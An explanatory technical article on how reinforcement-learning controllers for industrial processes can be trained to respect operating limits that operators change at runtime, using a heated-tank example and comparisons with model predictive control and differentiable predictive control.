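# Training learned process controllers to accept constraints specified at runtime

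## Why a trained controller ignores a limit added later

In process control, a computer reads temperatures, pressures, flows and levels from industrial equipment such as a reactor, boiler or distillation column, and adjusts valves and heaters to keep the process where the operators want it. Engineers have long built these controllers from fixed feedback rules or mathematical models of the plant. Over the last decade, researchers have also trained them by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A few of these trained controllers now run real equipment. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber maker, has controlled a distillation tower this way for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), a conference report sponsored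 by the supplier, Yokogawa.

A learned controller normally respects only the limits it was trained with. Operators change limits while the plant is running, but the controller keeps acting as it did before.

### Variables, setpoints and limits

A manipulated variable is a quantity the controller sets directly, such as a valve opening or a heater's power. A controlled variable is a measured quantity that the controller can only influence, such as a temperature or a level. A disturbance is an influence the controller cannot affect, such as weather or feed quality. A setpoint is the target value for a controlled variable. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the water temperature that a building's chiller works towards. A limit is an upper or lower bound on a manipulated or controlled variable, and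 it does not affect the control action until the process comes close to it.

*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) points out that the most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several limits meet. A good controller therefore keeps the unit close to these limits without crossing them. When an operator tightens one of them, the unit is in violation and the controller has to respond immediately, even if the change is too small to affect a unit running well inside its limits.

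Operators often change a controller's limits. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) examined 48 hours of data from a refinery column whose controller had 58 limits. The paper distinguishes the limits in the technical documentation from the temporary, usually tighter ones that operators set to get through a disturbance. One upper limit was set to 316, while the documentation gave 326. Operators changed another for 12 hours and then restored it. The control consultant Howard Boder writes in *Switching off* that operators at most plants can change limits, and can also remove non-critical variables from the controller and bring them back. Few sites lock these settings.

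### A heated tank

One small example will serve throughout. A tank of liquid has a temperature x, in degrees above its surroundings. A heater has power u, anywhere from 0 (off) to 1 (full). At each time step

x(next) = 0.9x + 10u

so the tank loses a tenth of its excess heat and gains up to 10 degrees from the heater. If u stays constant, x settles at 100u. The hotter the tank, the more profit it makes, and the operator has set an upper limit of 80.

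The best rule is easy to find by hand. Heat as much as possible without passing 80, which means choosing u so that the next temperature is exactly 80:

u = (80 − 0.9x)/10

with u held between 0 and 1. From cold, this rule runs the heater at full power for fifteen steps, uses about 0.85 on the sixteenth to land on 80, and holds 0.8 from then on.

### How a policy acquires its limits

A policy is the trained function that maps measurements to control actions. It is usually a neural network, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the simulator passes the current state to the policy, the policy returns an action, and the simulator returns the next state and a reward, a number that scores the step. In the tank, the reward could simply be the temperature. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024) describe the usual arrangement in *PC-Gym*, a library of simulated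 chemical processes. The network outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve, and the training program draws the action from that curve so that it tries many different actions. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actions that received higher rewards more likely. On the plant, engineers can remove the randomness by using the centre of the curve as the action.

A reward for heat alone would produce a policy that leaves the heater on full and takes the tank to 100. The standard way to bring in a limit is the constrained Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions that has a cost as well as a reward. With r for the reward and c for the cost at each of T steps, the problem is to find the policy that will

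maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

E is the average over many runs, which differ because of disturbances, and d is the cost budget. Many papers also shrink later terms by a discount factor slightly below 1 and write the budget as a threshold. For the tank, c is 1 whenever x is above 80 and 0 otherwise. Training algorithms often enforce the budget through a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on cost.

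The limit of 80 determines which steps count as violations, while the cost budget d determines how many violations the policy may commit on average. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, starts at 80 and has a budget of 10. A policy could hold 80 for ninety steps and then run the heater at full power for the last ten. It would meet the budget exactly, earn more reward than a policy that stayed at 80, and finish at 93 degrees. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, call this average guarantee statistical safety, and warn that process plants typically need the limit to hold at every step. A stricter formulation, which the *PC-Gym* paper uses, caps the probability of a violation at each step separately.

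With a budget of zero, the ideal trained policy for the tank is the rule already found by hand. A real network would only approximate that rule, but the problem is easier to see in the exact version.

Now the operator lowers the limit to 70. The tank is at 80, so the policy computes (80 − 72)/10 = 0.8, and the tank stays at 80, violating the new limit at every step from then on. The cost function used in training still counts no violations because its threshold is 80.

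Multiplied out, the rule becomes u = 8 − 0.09x, and the limit of 80 is now part of the constant 8. In a rule this simple, an engineer could find that constant and change it to 7. In a neural network, the limit's influence is spread over the weights, and there is usually no such constant to edit.

More training would not help a policy that receives only x. At x = 75, the right action is full power under a limit of 80 and 0.25 under a limit of 70. The policy must return the same action in both cases, so no setting of its weights can be right for both. If the trainer varied the limit between 70 and 80 without passing it to the policy, and allowed no violations, the best available policy would always hold x at 70 and lose the profit from the extra ten degrees whenever the limit was 80.

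One exception is a new limit on a manipulated variable, which software between the policy and the plant can enforce by cutting the command down to the permitted range. If the operator caps the heater at 0.6, the old policy still outputs higher values, but the software holds the heater at the cap and the tank settles at 60. Limits on controlled variables cannot be enforced this way because, as Luo and colleagues note, meeting them requires predicting the effect of each action.

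### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) is the established method for plants with many interacting variables and limits. It uses an explicit model of the process to predict the effect of a sequence of future adjustments. At each execution, according to Qin and Badgwell, the controller reads the current measurements, corrects its prediction, determines which variables the operator has enabled and which valves can still move, and solves an optimisation problem for the best sequence of moves. It sends only the first move to the plant and repeats the whole calculation at the next interval.

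The limits enter this calculation as data, as the measurements do. When the tank's operator changes the limit from 80 to 70, the next optimisation uses 70. With 70 as a hard limit, that optimisation has no solution at first, because the tank can fall only to 72 in one step even with the heater off. Industrial controllers, including the one Vargan and colleagues studied, handle this by letting the solver exceed some limits at a penalty. The tank then goes to 72 with the heater off, to 70 with the heater at 0.52, and stays there with the heater at 0.7.

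*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann et al., 2025) compares the two methods in what it describes as simplified terms. It rates model predictive control as inherently adaptable, whereas reinforcement learning needs retraining. A change in the cost function or operating range may require an entirely new set of training data. Safe reinforcement learning has a similar limitation. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu et al., 2023) observes that most methods in the field train at one fixed cost budget and are hard to use at any other afterwards.

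A stored function can adapt to a new limit, as online optimisation does, if the limit is an input when the controller runs. Explicit MPC, a variant for small problems, solves the optimisation in advance and stores the answer as a formula, such as the tank rule u = (80 − 0.9x)/10. This rule has the limit of 80 built in, so it cannot respond to a change, just like a neural network trained without the limit as an input. If the controller instead stores u = (L − 0.9x)/10, where L is the limit, it adapts as soon as L changes. Some learned controllers already treat their targets this way. For example, a goal-conditioned policy receives the setpoint as an extra input.

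For the tank, MPC is the better choice. Where a good model exists, most of the published comparisons that Reiter and colleagues collected found MPC ahead, by under 4% in two cases and 16% in another. A trained policy makes more sense where the plant model is poor or hard for an optimiser to use, or where the optimisation cannot finish in time. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that MPC adapts to new goals only if its model is accurate enough and its solver meets the deadline. A trained policy does its heavy computing beforehand. The engineers at ENEOS deliberately chose a tower that conventional control had not fully automated, where operators were still adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes.

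### Four degrees of novelty

Limits added after training vary in difficulty, so it helps to sort them by how much they differ from anything in training.

1. **A new value of a known limit.** The operator moves the tank's upper limit from 80 to 70. If training covered limits from 60 to 90, then 70 is interpolation, a value between those already seen, and 50 would be extrapolation.
2. **A known limit switched on or off.** The operator removes the temperature limit, and the best action becomes full power. Dropping and restoring variables, which Boder describes as routine, belongs here.
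3. **A new combination of known limits.** Training included a lower limit on temperature and a cap on the heater, but never the two together. A tank that must stay above 65 with its heater capped at 0.6 has been given an impossible task, since 0.6 sustains only 60, although each limit is harmless alone.
4. **A kind of limit that training never included.** The site introduces an energy quota: over any hundred steps the heater may use no more than the equivalent of sixty at full power.

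Training may be able to cover the first three, because an engineer can list them beforehand as numbers, with a value and an on/off flag for each known limit. A simulator can then draw such lists at random, and the policy can take the list as an input. Testing is needed to find out whether the policy behaves well on a list that never came up in training. The review *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) cautions that neural networks' weak extrapolation often confines trained controllers to conditions similar to those of training. One change by an operator can also be interpolation in one respect and extrapolation in another, as *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes of contexts with several dimensions.

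Combinations are the hardest of the three because there are so many. The refinery column has 58 limits, and turning each on or off gives about 290 quadrillion combinations, even if their values never change. Most would never occur, but simulation can cover only a tiny fraction of those that might, so the policy has to generalise to the rest.

Timing also matters, at every degree. Research on generalisation usually describes each task by a context, a set of parameters that selects one version of the problem. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the context as fixed for a whole run, but an operator changes it partway through. The tank is then at 80 under a limit of 70, a state that a policy trained from cold under a constant limit of 70 might never have reached in training.

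If training included no cost function for an energy quota, nothing rewarded the controller for complying with it. Adding a spare input for future limits does not solve this if the input stays at zero throughout training. The algorithm never adjusts the weights attached to that input, so the policy's response when someone switches it on depends on their initial values. The policy may also lack a measurement it needs. Two tanks at 80 degrees need different actions if one has nearly spent its quota and the other has most of it left, but a policy that sees only temperature cannot distinguish them.

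The zero-shot survey points out that it is easy to construct problems where generalising to new contexts is impossible without strong knowledge of those contexts. That knowledge has to come from outside the training runs.

MPC also has trouble with limits added later. According to Boder, one reason operators switch advanced controllers off is that a variable missing from the controller has become a constraint. Engineers then have to add a model of how that variable responds, but they can leave the other models unchanged, whereas a learned policy generally needs retraining.

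Engineers can sometimes turn a new kind of limit into one the policy already accepts. Suppose the site sets a maximum temperature for the tank's wall, and engineers calculate that the wall stays below it whenever the liquid is under 65 degrees. The operator can then enter 65 as the liquid's limit. Designers can also prepare for a limit before deployment. If they simulate an energy quota during training and include the energy used so far among the policy's measurements, the quota is already a known limit when the policy reaches the plant.

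## Giving the policy the limit as an input

Setpoint inputs have a longer research record than limit inputs, and much of what researchers have learned from them carries over.

### Policies that take a setpoint

To train a goal-conditioned policy, the training program draws a goal g, usually a setpoint, at the start of each simulated run. It passes the goal to the policy along with the measurements and scores every step against it. The aim is a single set of weights that does well on average over the goals:

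maximise E[r(x₁, g) + r(x₂, g) + … + r(x_T, g)]

The average now runs over goals as well as disturbances.

In their survey of process systems engineering, Bloor and colleagues describe two ways to write the reward. A sparse reward depends only on whether the variable is close enough to the goal. For the tank, it could be 0 within one degree of the setpoint and −1 otherwise. A dense reward depends on the distance to the goal, for example −|x − g|. Sparse rewards make early training slow, because an untrained policy rarely lands within one degree and so almost always scores −1. Dense rewards guide the policy from the first step, but Bloor and colleagues warn that training can then settle on a mediocre strategy.

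Many algorithms also train a critic, a function that predicts future reward or cost from a state and an action. The critic needs the goal as an input too, because switching the heater off at 75 degrees is right for a setpoint of 65 and wrong for one of 90.

Hindsight experience replay makes sparse rewards easier to learn from. Suppose the setpoint was 80, but the policy left the heater at half power and the tank ended near 50. The run failed to reach 80, but the program can relabel it by replacing the stored setpoint with 50 and recomputing the rewards, which makes it an example of how to reach 50. The relabelled run is valid because the tank's physics do not depend on the setpoint. The technique requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions an earlier policy chose. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that learns from the current policy's own runs,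 cannot use relabelled data directly.

Relabelling helps less when the reward is dense, as it usually is in process control. *PPAAS* (2025), a paper on choosing component sizes for electronic circuits, notes that relabelling can even reduce sample efficiency when rewards are dense. It may be more useful for limits, where the cost is typically 0 or 1. A step that takes the tank from 76 to 77 degrees has a cost of 0 under a limit of 80 and 1 under a limit of 70, so the program can reuse one simulated step with many different limits.

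### How well setpoint inputs work

In *PC-Gym*, Bloor and colleagues included the setpoint among the policy's inputs for a simulated chemical reactor. During each 25-minute run, the target concentration went from 0.85 to 0.9 and then to 0.87. All three algorithms followed the changes after 50,000 training steps, although PPO stayed slightly off the first and third targets. Training and testing used the same schedule, so the experiment does not show whether the policies could follow new setpoints.

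In *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control*, Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023) trained a policy to adjust a pump so that the water level in the lower of two stacked tanks matched a setpoint drawn at random between 0 and 10 cm. In simulation, PPO learned the task, but it needed 20,000 to 25,000 samples to match a roughly tuned proportional controller, whose output is a multiple of the current error plus a constant. PPO failed on a real pair of tanks, where after 15,000 samples, or more than eight hours of operation, the policy apparently still ran the pump at maximum whatever the setpoint.

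An untrained network does not react usefully to its setpoint input, so random setpoints do not move the water in the tanks to different levels, and the data contain little about how to reach those levels. When Zhang and colleagues added a proportional controller's output to the network's, the water followed the setpoint from the start and the policy learned on the real tanks. A limit input can fail in the same way if the untrained policy never brings the process near the limit.

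Setpoints outside the training range are a harder test. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) built a policy around a PID controller, the standard industrial feedback rule, which reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. At each step, the network chooses the PID controller's gains, which determine how strongly the controller reacts, and the controller then sets the coolant temperature and inlet flow. The network's inputs are the current and two previous values of both the measurements and the setpoints.

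Training consisted of three simulated runs with three setpoints each, covering product concentrations from 0.1 to 0.8. The test setpoints were 0.075, 0.45 and 0.75, in that order. Only 0.075 lay outside the training range, and 0.75 had appeared in training. The score penalises squared setpoint error and control effort, so values closer to zero are better. The control-informed policy scored −1.33, a PID controller with fixed gains tuned on the training setpoints scored −1.77, and an ordinary network that set the actions directly scored −2.08. The paper attributes the ordinary network's score to poor tracking at 0.075, but the scores cover the whole schedule and do not show how each controller performed at that setpoint.

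The second test used setpoints of 0.45 and then 0.88. Both the control-informed policy and the fixed PID controller became unstable, scoring −4.04 and −6.81 respectively. At high coolant temperatures, a second reaction consumes the product, so extra heat yields less and less of it and eventually reduces the concentration. The controller must then react more weakly, or even in the opposite direction, which training had not required. With training setpoints extended to the top of the operating range, the policy learned to reduce its gain and scored −2.07.

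The setpoint 0.88 is further outside the training range than 0.075, but more importantly, the reactor responds differently there. Likewise, a limit that moves a plant into a region where it behaves differently is risky even if the limit's value is only slightly outside the training range. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a policy may interpolate to nearby goals but can fail abruptly outside the trained region. Even within that region, success on some goals does not guarantee success on all of them.

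### From setpoints to limits

A controller can take its setpoint as an input and still have fixed limits. In *MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control* (2023), the policy receives the state and a target that changes from run to run, but the limits on the state stay the same, and training penalizes violations of them.

The tank rule that takes its upper limit as an input, here written b, is

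u = clip((b − 0.9x)/10, 0, 1)

where clip holds the result between 0 and 1. The cost of a step becomes 1 when x is above b, so the critic that predicts cost needs b too.

The ideal policy for reaching a setpoint g is the same formula with g in place of b, but only because the tank earns more the hotter it gets and the limit always decides where it settles. If the operator wants 60 degrees and also sets a limit, the policy becomes

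u = clip((min(g, b) − 0.9x)/10, 0, 1)

Lowering b from 80 to 70 should now have no effect. The network has to learn when the limit should affect its output and when it shouldn't, so training needs runs of both kinds.

### Scaling the limit

Networks generally train better when their inputs are of similar size, so engineers rescale them, often to between −1 and 1. For the tank, the obvious choice is to divide both x and b by 100. Writing x′ and b′ for the results, the ideal rule between the heater's bounds becomes

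u = 10b′ − 9x′

The action here is a small difference between two large terms, so small errors in the weights have large effects. If the network learned a weight of 10.1 instead of 10, the tank would settle at 80.8 when the limit is 80.

Suppose instead that the policy receives the distance to the limit in units of ten degrees, D = (b − x)/10, together with x′. The same rule is then

u = D + x′

A weight of 1.01 on D does not change where the tank settles, but the same weight on x′ makes it settle 0.08 degrees over the limit, a tenth of the earlier error.

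The distance D alone would not be enough, because D is zero at every limit, but the tank needs a heater power of 0.8 to stay at 80 and 0.6 to stay at 60. The battery controller in *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (Omidi, Mishra and Almassalkhi, 2026) accordingly receives both the state of charge and its distance from the upper and lower charge limits.

Using the distance to the limit also helps with limits outside the training range, but only partly. If training covered limits from 60 to 90 degrees, a limit of 50 gives the policy temperatures and distances that each occurred in training but never together, such as 48 degrees with two degrees to spare.

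### Limits that come and go

When an operator removes a limit, its input slot still needs a value. Zero is a poor choice if the slot holds the raw limit, because the policy would treat it as a limit of zero degrees. The tank's heater adds at most 10 degrees per step, so a limit more than 10 degrees away never affects the best action. The engineer can therefore cap D at 1 and use 1 for "no limit".

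On a slow plant with many interacting variables, the distance at which a limit starts to matter may be unknown. The usual alternative is to give the policy two inputs: a flag that is 1 when the limit is in force and 0 when it is not, and the limit's value. When the flag is 0, the value input needs a standard filler, and the plant software must use the same filler as the simulator. If training always used the filler but the plant software leaves the old value of 80 in place, the policy receives a combination of inputs that never occurred in training.

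Fixed slots work when engineers can list every limit in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) defines a common form, the box constraint, which keeps each variable between a lower and an upper bound. Each variable then needs two values and two flags. Several upper limits on one variable need only one slot because only the lowest one matters. If the documentation gives 80 and the operator enters 70, the policy receives 70. The refinery column with 58 limits would need 116 inputs for its limits alone, a value and a flag for each.

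A set encoder avoids the need for a fixed list of limits. Each active limit becomes a short record containing the variable, the direction and the value. One small network processes every record, and the program combines the results by adding them or taking the largest value of each output. The policy's input therefore has the same size for any number of limits and does not depend on their order. Adding can hide one urgent limit among many harmless ones, while taking the largest may lose the combined effect of several. The encoder also accepts a record for a variable that was never limited in training, but there is no reason to expect the policy to respond sensibly.

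Rules that are not simple bounds can be encoded in other ways. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) mentions work that expresses constraints in formal logic or ordinary language.

### Planned changes

Operators sometimes know about a change beforehand, for example when maintenance will lower a limit at noon. A policy that receives only the current limit cannot prepare for the change. With such a policy, when the tank's limit drops from 80 to 70, the temperature is above the new limit when the change takes effect and one step later.

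With advance notice, the policy can avoid both violations. Even with the heater off, the tank can cool to 70 in one step only if it starts no hotter than 77.8. The policy therefore reduces the heater to 0.58 two steps before the new limit begins and switches it off one step before, so the tank is at exactly 70 when the limit takes effect. This gives up a little over two degrees for one step.

The policy can receive upcoming limits as a list covering the next several steps, or as the next value and the time until it applies. The notice must be at least as long as the largest change takes. For a planned drop from 80 to 50, for example, the tank must start cooling five steps ahead. Past values do not provide this notice. The control-informed policy of Bloor and colleagues receives previous setpoints, but it cannot anticipate the next one.

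### Limits and cost budgets

Most research on policies that take a constraint as an input varies the cost budget, not the limit on a variable. Recent examples are *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which trains a policy to work at different budgets, and *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which aims to keep the total cost below the budget by a safety margin.

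The budget d sets how often the tank may cross 80, so giving the tank policy d as an input would not let an operator lower the limit to 70. To lower the limit, the engineer has to change the cost function.

Wachi and colleagues compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint. About half of the algorithms they list use the expected total cost. The formulation closest to an operator's limit is one that requires

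c(x, u) ≤ ξ at every step, with certainty

where the threshold ξ may change over time. Their example is a speed limit that changes during a drive. With x/100 as the cost and b/100 as the threshold, this is exactly the tank's limit. They list only two algorithms for it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also applies its constraint at every step, as h(x) ≤ 0, which becomes x − b ≤ 0 for the tank.

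An engineer can still use a budget-based algorithm for a limit on a variable, with some conversion. The limit goes into the cost, which is 1 when x is above b, and b becomes an input to the policy and the critic. That leaves the choice of budget. Wachi and colleagues use a simple inequality here:

probability of any violation in a run ≤ expected number of violating steps

A budget of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of runs contain a violation, if the trained policy meets the budget. The budget can be much stricter than this target requires. If 5% of runs have 20 violating steps each and the rest have none, the target is met, but the expected number of violations per run is 1, twenty times the budget. The inequality also requires an undiscounted total, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts as only about 0.37.

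If the cost is the temperature itself, the budget constrains only the average temperature over the run. A limit of 80 over 100 steps becomes a budget of 8,000, and lowering the limit to 70 means entering 7,000 instead. A tank that spends half the run at 90 and half at 50 stays within the 7,000 budget, even though it exceeds the limit of 70 for half the run.

The converted problem has another difficulty when a limit changes during a run. If the limit drops to 70 while the tank is at 80, the tank is immediately in violation, so no policy can satisfy a budget close to zero. One remedy is to count only avoidable violations, those where the next temperature exceeds both b and 0.9x, the lowest the tank could have reached. On a real plant, this requires a model of how fast each variable can respond.

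Some of the constraints operators specify really are budgets. If the tank's energy quota applies to each 100-step shift, the cost of each step is u and the budget is 60. Wachi and colleagues show that the total stays within such a budget exactly when each step's cost is no more than the amount remaining. If the policy receives the remaining quota as an input, starting at 60 and falling by u at each step, the budget becomes an ordinary limit on the next action. The policy still has to learn to spread the quota sensibly over the shift.

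### Limits on manipulated variables

Policy networks often produce an output a between −1 and 1, and a fixed formula converts it to the units of the valve or heater. When an operator changes the permitted range, the formula can use the new bounds:

u = low + (a + 1)/2 × (high − low)

Rescaling the policy's output to the current bounds makes every output a permitted action. With bounds of 0 and 1, an output of 0.4 on a scale from -1 to 1 gives a heater power of 0.7. If the operator caps the heater at 0.6, the same output gives 0.42. A tank at 70 degrees under a limit of 70 needs a power as close to 0.7 as the cap allows, which is 0.6, so the rescaling reduces the power unnecessarily. As the tank cools, the policy increases its output, and the temperature eventually settles at 60, the highest the cap allows.

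Feedback does not always correct the error. For example, the ideal policy for a limit of 80, with outputs scaled for heater bounds of 0 and 1, settles at 79.1 when it is rescaled for a cap of 0.9. The cap should make no difference, because holding 80 takes only 0.8. If the lower bound is instead raised to 0.3, which should also make no difference at 80 degrees, the rescaled policy settles at 80.8 and permanently violates the temperature limit.

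The policy can compensate for the rescaling if it receives the bounds as input. To get a power of 0.8, it needs an output of 0.6 when the cap is 1 and 0.78 when the cap is 0.9. Omidi and colleagues use the same rescaling formula for a battery that smooths the output of a solar plant. The permitted charging power changes every minute with the sunshine, the battery's charge and the grid's limit on sudden changes, and the policy receives the centre and half-width of the current range. On three real solar datasets, it needed 47.5% to 62.6% less battery capacity than a conventional controller while keeping within the grid's limit. The study compared the policy with other kinds of controller, so we can't tell how much supplying the bounds contributed.

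The simpler alternative is to clip the output at the bound, as the software did for the capped heater earlier and as *MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control* does. Clipping can hinder training because all outputs beyond the bound have the same effect, so the algorithm cannot rank them. *Time-Varying Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Control* (Jeong, Ku and Park, 2024) reports this problem with a simulated battery that traded electricity at UK wholesale prices. Without any training signal about the permitted range, the policy sold the initial charge and then did nothing, earning an average of $4.78 per half hour. A reward penalty for leaving the range raised this to $11.51, and a separate training term that pushed the output back into range raised it to $14.88. The study used a single price series with 500 half-hour test points and did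 not try rescaling.

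## Choosing the limits to train on in simulation

A policy can learn what a limit input means only from runs in which that input varies, so the training program draws a random set of limits (a randomized constraint set) for each simulated run. Drawing them takes almost no computing time. It matters which limits the program draws and how often, because the policy will do well on common draws and may do badly on rare ones.

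### The training loop

For the heated tank, the loop could look like this:

1. The program draws a starting temperature, an upper limit and a series of disturbances, for example 52 degrees, a limit of 74, and draughts that cool the tank by up to a degree per step.
2. It simulates the run. At each step the policy receives the temperature and the limit and returns a heater power.
3. It adds up the profit, which is the temperature, and subtracts a penalty for every degree above 74.
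4. After a batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the average score, and the loop starts again with new draws.

Domain randomization uses the same loop but draws the plant's properties instead of the limits. Robotics researchers vary masses, friction, motor strength and sensor noise in simulation so that the policy also works on a real robot, whose exact properties they don't know.

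Not knowing the heater's strength lowers the profit a policy can earn. Suppose full heater power adds between 8 and 16 degrees per step, but the exact amount is unknown. A policy that sees only the temperature and must never exceed 80 has to choose a power that would be safe at 16. On the actual tank, which gains 10 degrees, the temperature settles at about 75.5, and the policy permanently loses 4.5 degrees of profit however well the network trains. Varying the limit doesn't force this loss because the policy receives the limit's value. The rule u = clip((b − 0.9x)/10, 0, 1) is optimal for every limit b, so a network that reproduced it would lose nothing at 80 by also training at 70.

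A simulator can vary both the constraints and the plant's dynamics. *Zero-Shot Function Encoder-Based Differentiable Predictive Control* (2025) represents the constraints and objective with one set of numbers and the dynamics with another, and its policy takes both sets as inputs.

### Differentiable predictive control

Reinforcement learning usually treats the simulator as a black box, trying actions and making the ones that scored well more likely. If the simulator consists of smooth equations, the program can instead calculate how a small change in each of the policy's weights would change the score. Differentiable predictive control (DPC) trains policies this way. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees* (Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie, 2022) describes DPC for linear plants, such as the tank, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current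 state and the action.

Each training example consists of a start state, the setpoints for the coming steps, and the numbers that define the limits. Engineers can sample these values from a uniform distribution or take them from plant records, and they don't have to solve an MPC problem to produce an example. The policy can take the setpoints and limits as inputs, which makes it a constraint-conditioned policy.

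For one temperature x with setpoint r and upper limit b, and one heater u with cap c, the training loss is the average over all draws and steps of

(x − r)² + Q₁u² + Q₂ max(0, x − b)² + Q₃ max(0, u − c)²

The first two terms penalise setpoint error and heater use. The other two are zero inside the limits and grow with the size of a violation. The weights Q₁ to Q₃ set how much each term counts.

The program then works backwards from the loss to the temperature, the heater power and finally the weights. If a tank is at 80 with a limit of 70 and the heater at 0.8, the next temperature is 80 again, 10 degrees too high. With Q₂ = 1, the penalty falls by about 20 for each degree of cooling, and each 0.1 of heater power adds one degree, so training pushes the weights towards less heat here. The same 0.1 also adds 0.9 degrees a step later and 0.81 a step after that, and the calculation includes those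 effects. A penalty of only 0 or 1 would not work, because it is flat on both sides of the limit and gives no direction for improvement.

Because the limits enter only as penalties, the best policy under this loss may violate them slightly. For example, suppose the earlier tank, which earns one unit of profit per degree, incurs a penalty of Q₂(x − b)² when its temperature x exceeds the limit b. The best temperature is then 1/(2Q₂) degrees above the limit, which is 0.5 degrees for Q₂ = 1 and 0.05 degrees for Q₂ = 10. A penalty proportional to the excess, with a weight above 1, puts the optimum exactly on the limit. *SD-DPC* (2026), a variant of this method, still enforces its limits in practice only through penalties.

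A logarithmic barrier is stricter and rises steeply as the process approaches the limit from inside, but it is undefined beyond the limit, where a sudden cut to that limit leaves the tank. Limits on manipulated variables are easier to enforce. *Learning to Control PDEs with Differentiable Predictive Control and Time-Integrated Neural Operators* (2025) passes the network's output through a function that levels off at the bounds, so no penalty is needed.

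### Tests in simulation and on a laboratory device

The simulated test closest to a changing limit comes from a 2022 study of linear plants by Drgoňa and colleagues. A two-variable system had to reach a target without entering an elliptical forbidden region. The researchers drew 30,000 combinations of start state, target and ellipse, and trained the policy on a third of them. It took 3.5 milliseconds on average to compute its actions, while a standard online solver took 135. The researchers call the paths near-optimal based on plots, but they don't report the number of violations for this test. Training varied the ellipse's size, but the listed policy inputs don't include it, so the policy could not have adapted to that part of the constraint.

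They do count violations in a simulated building, where the controller followed a daily temperature cycle between 18 and 22 °C. Each controller ran once on the exact model and once with random errors in the model and random disturbances to the building's temperatures:

| Controller | Average violation, exact model | Average violation, with errors and disturbances | Average heat use, exact model | Average heat use, with errors and disturbances |
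|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPC | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1111 | 1139 |
| Standard MPC | 0.000 | 1.106 | 897 | 866 |
| Robust MPC | 0.000 | 0.066 | 899 | 836 |
| PPO | 2.525 | 3.546 | 531 | 526 |

Of the four controllers, only DPC avoided violations in both cases, but it used 24% more heat than standard MPC on the exact model. The comparison with PPO is weaker because PPO had only 30,000 training episodes and might have improved with more.

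In *Differentiable Predictive Control*, Drgoňa, Kiš and colleagues (2020) ran a laboratory test with moving limits on FlexyAir, a device in which a fan blows air up a tube to hold a float at a chosen height. They trained a neural network to model the device from about 9,000 measurements, or 38 minutes of operation, and then trained the policy entirely on that model. In training, the setpoint and both limits followed sine waves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lower limit stayed between 0.1 and 0.4 and the upper limit between 0.6 and 0.9.

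On the real device, with a Raspberry Pi running the policy, the setpoint and limits again moved as waves. The float stayed inside the limits even when the setpoint went outside them. This is good evidence that a limit input can work on hardware, at least with measurement noise and a learned model. However, the task was easier than handling an operator's sudden cut to a limit, because the policy received the limits for the next 32 steps (8 seconds), the waves were like those in training, and the ranges kept the limits at least 0.2 apart.

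The same study shows why engineers would not just store an explicit MPC solution. With a horizon of ten steps, the explicit controller took 66.5 hours to construct and 65 megabytes to store, even though its inputs did not include the limits. DPC took 0.1 hours and 17 kilobytes.

### What the probability guarantees cover

Penalties cannot promise that a policy respects its limits, so the 2022 study adds a check by simulation. Run the trained policy m times from random start states and let p̂ be the fraction of successful runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

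true success probability ≥ p̂ − √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

With 5,000 runs and 99% confidence, the margin subtracted from the observed success rate is 0.023, so the guaranteed success rate is only 97.7% even if every run succeeds. Guaranteeing 99.9% would take more than 2.6 million runs without a failure. Drgoňa and colleagues report a lower bound of 0.959 after training on 1,000 samples, and 0.9785 after training on more.

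The guarantee assumes that the simulated model matches the plant exactly, and that the runs are independent of each other and of the training data. But the published procedure tests the policy on the start states used in training. It also gives each run half a point for stability and half for staying within the limits, then treats the average as the probability of achieving both. A score of 0.98 could mean that every run was stable but 4% broke a limit. An engineer can avoid both problems by testing on new start states and counting a run as a success only if it meets every condition.

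Drgoňa, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Stochastic Parametric Differentiable Predictive Control Policies*, extend the method to random disturbances. They draw limits and start states together, then simulate each combination under several disturbance sequences. In one example they report a success probability of at least 0.9951 with 99% confidence, based on 33,330 runs. With that many runs, their formula gives at most 0.991 at 99% confidence, even if no run fails. The error probably comes from entering 0.99 as δ, which corresponds to 1% confidence. The runs also share start states in groups of ten, so they are not independent. Counting each start state once lowers the maximum to 0.972.

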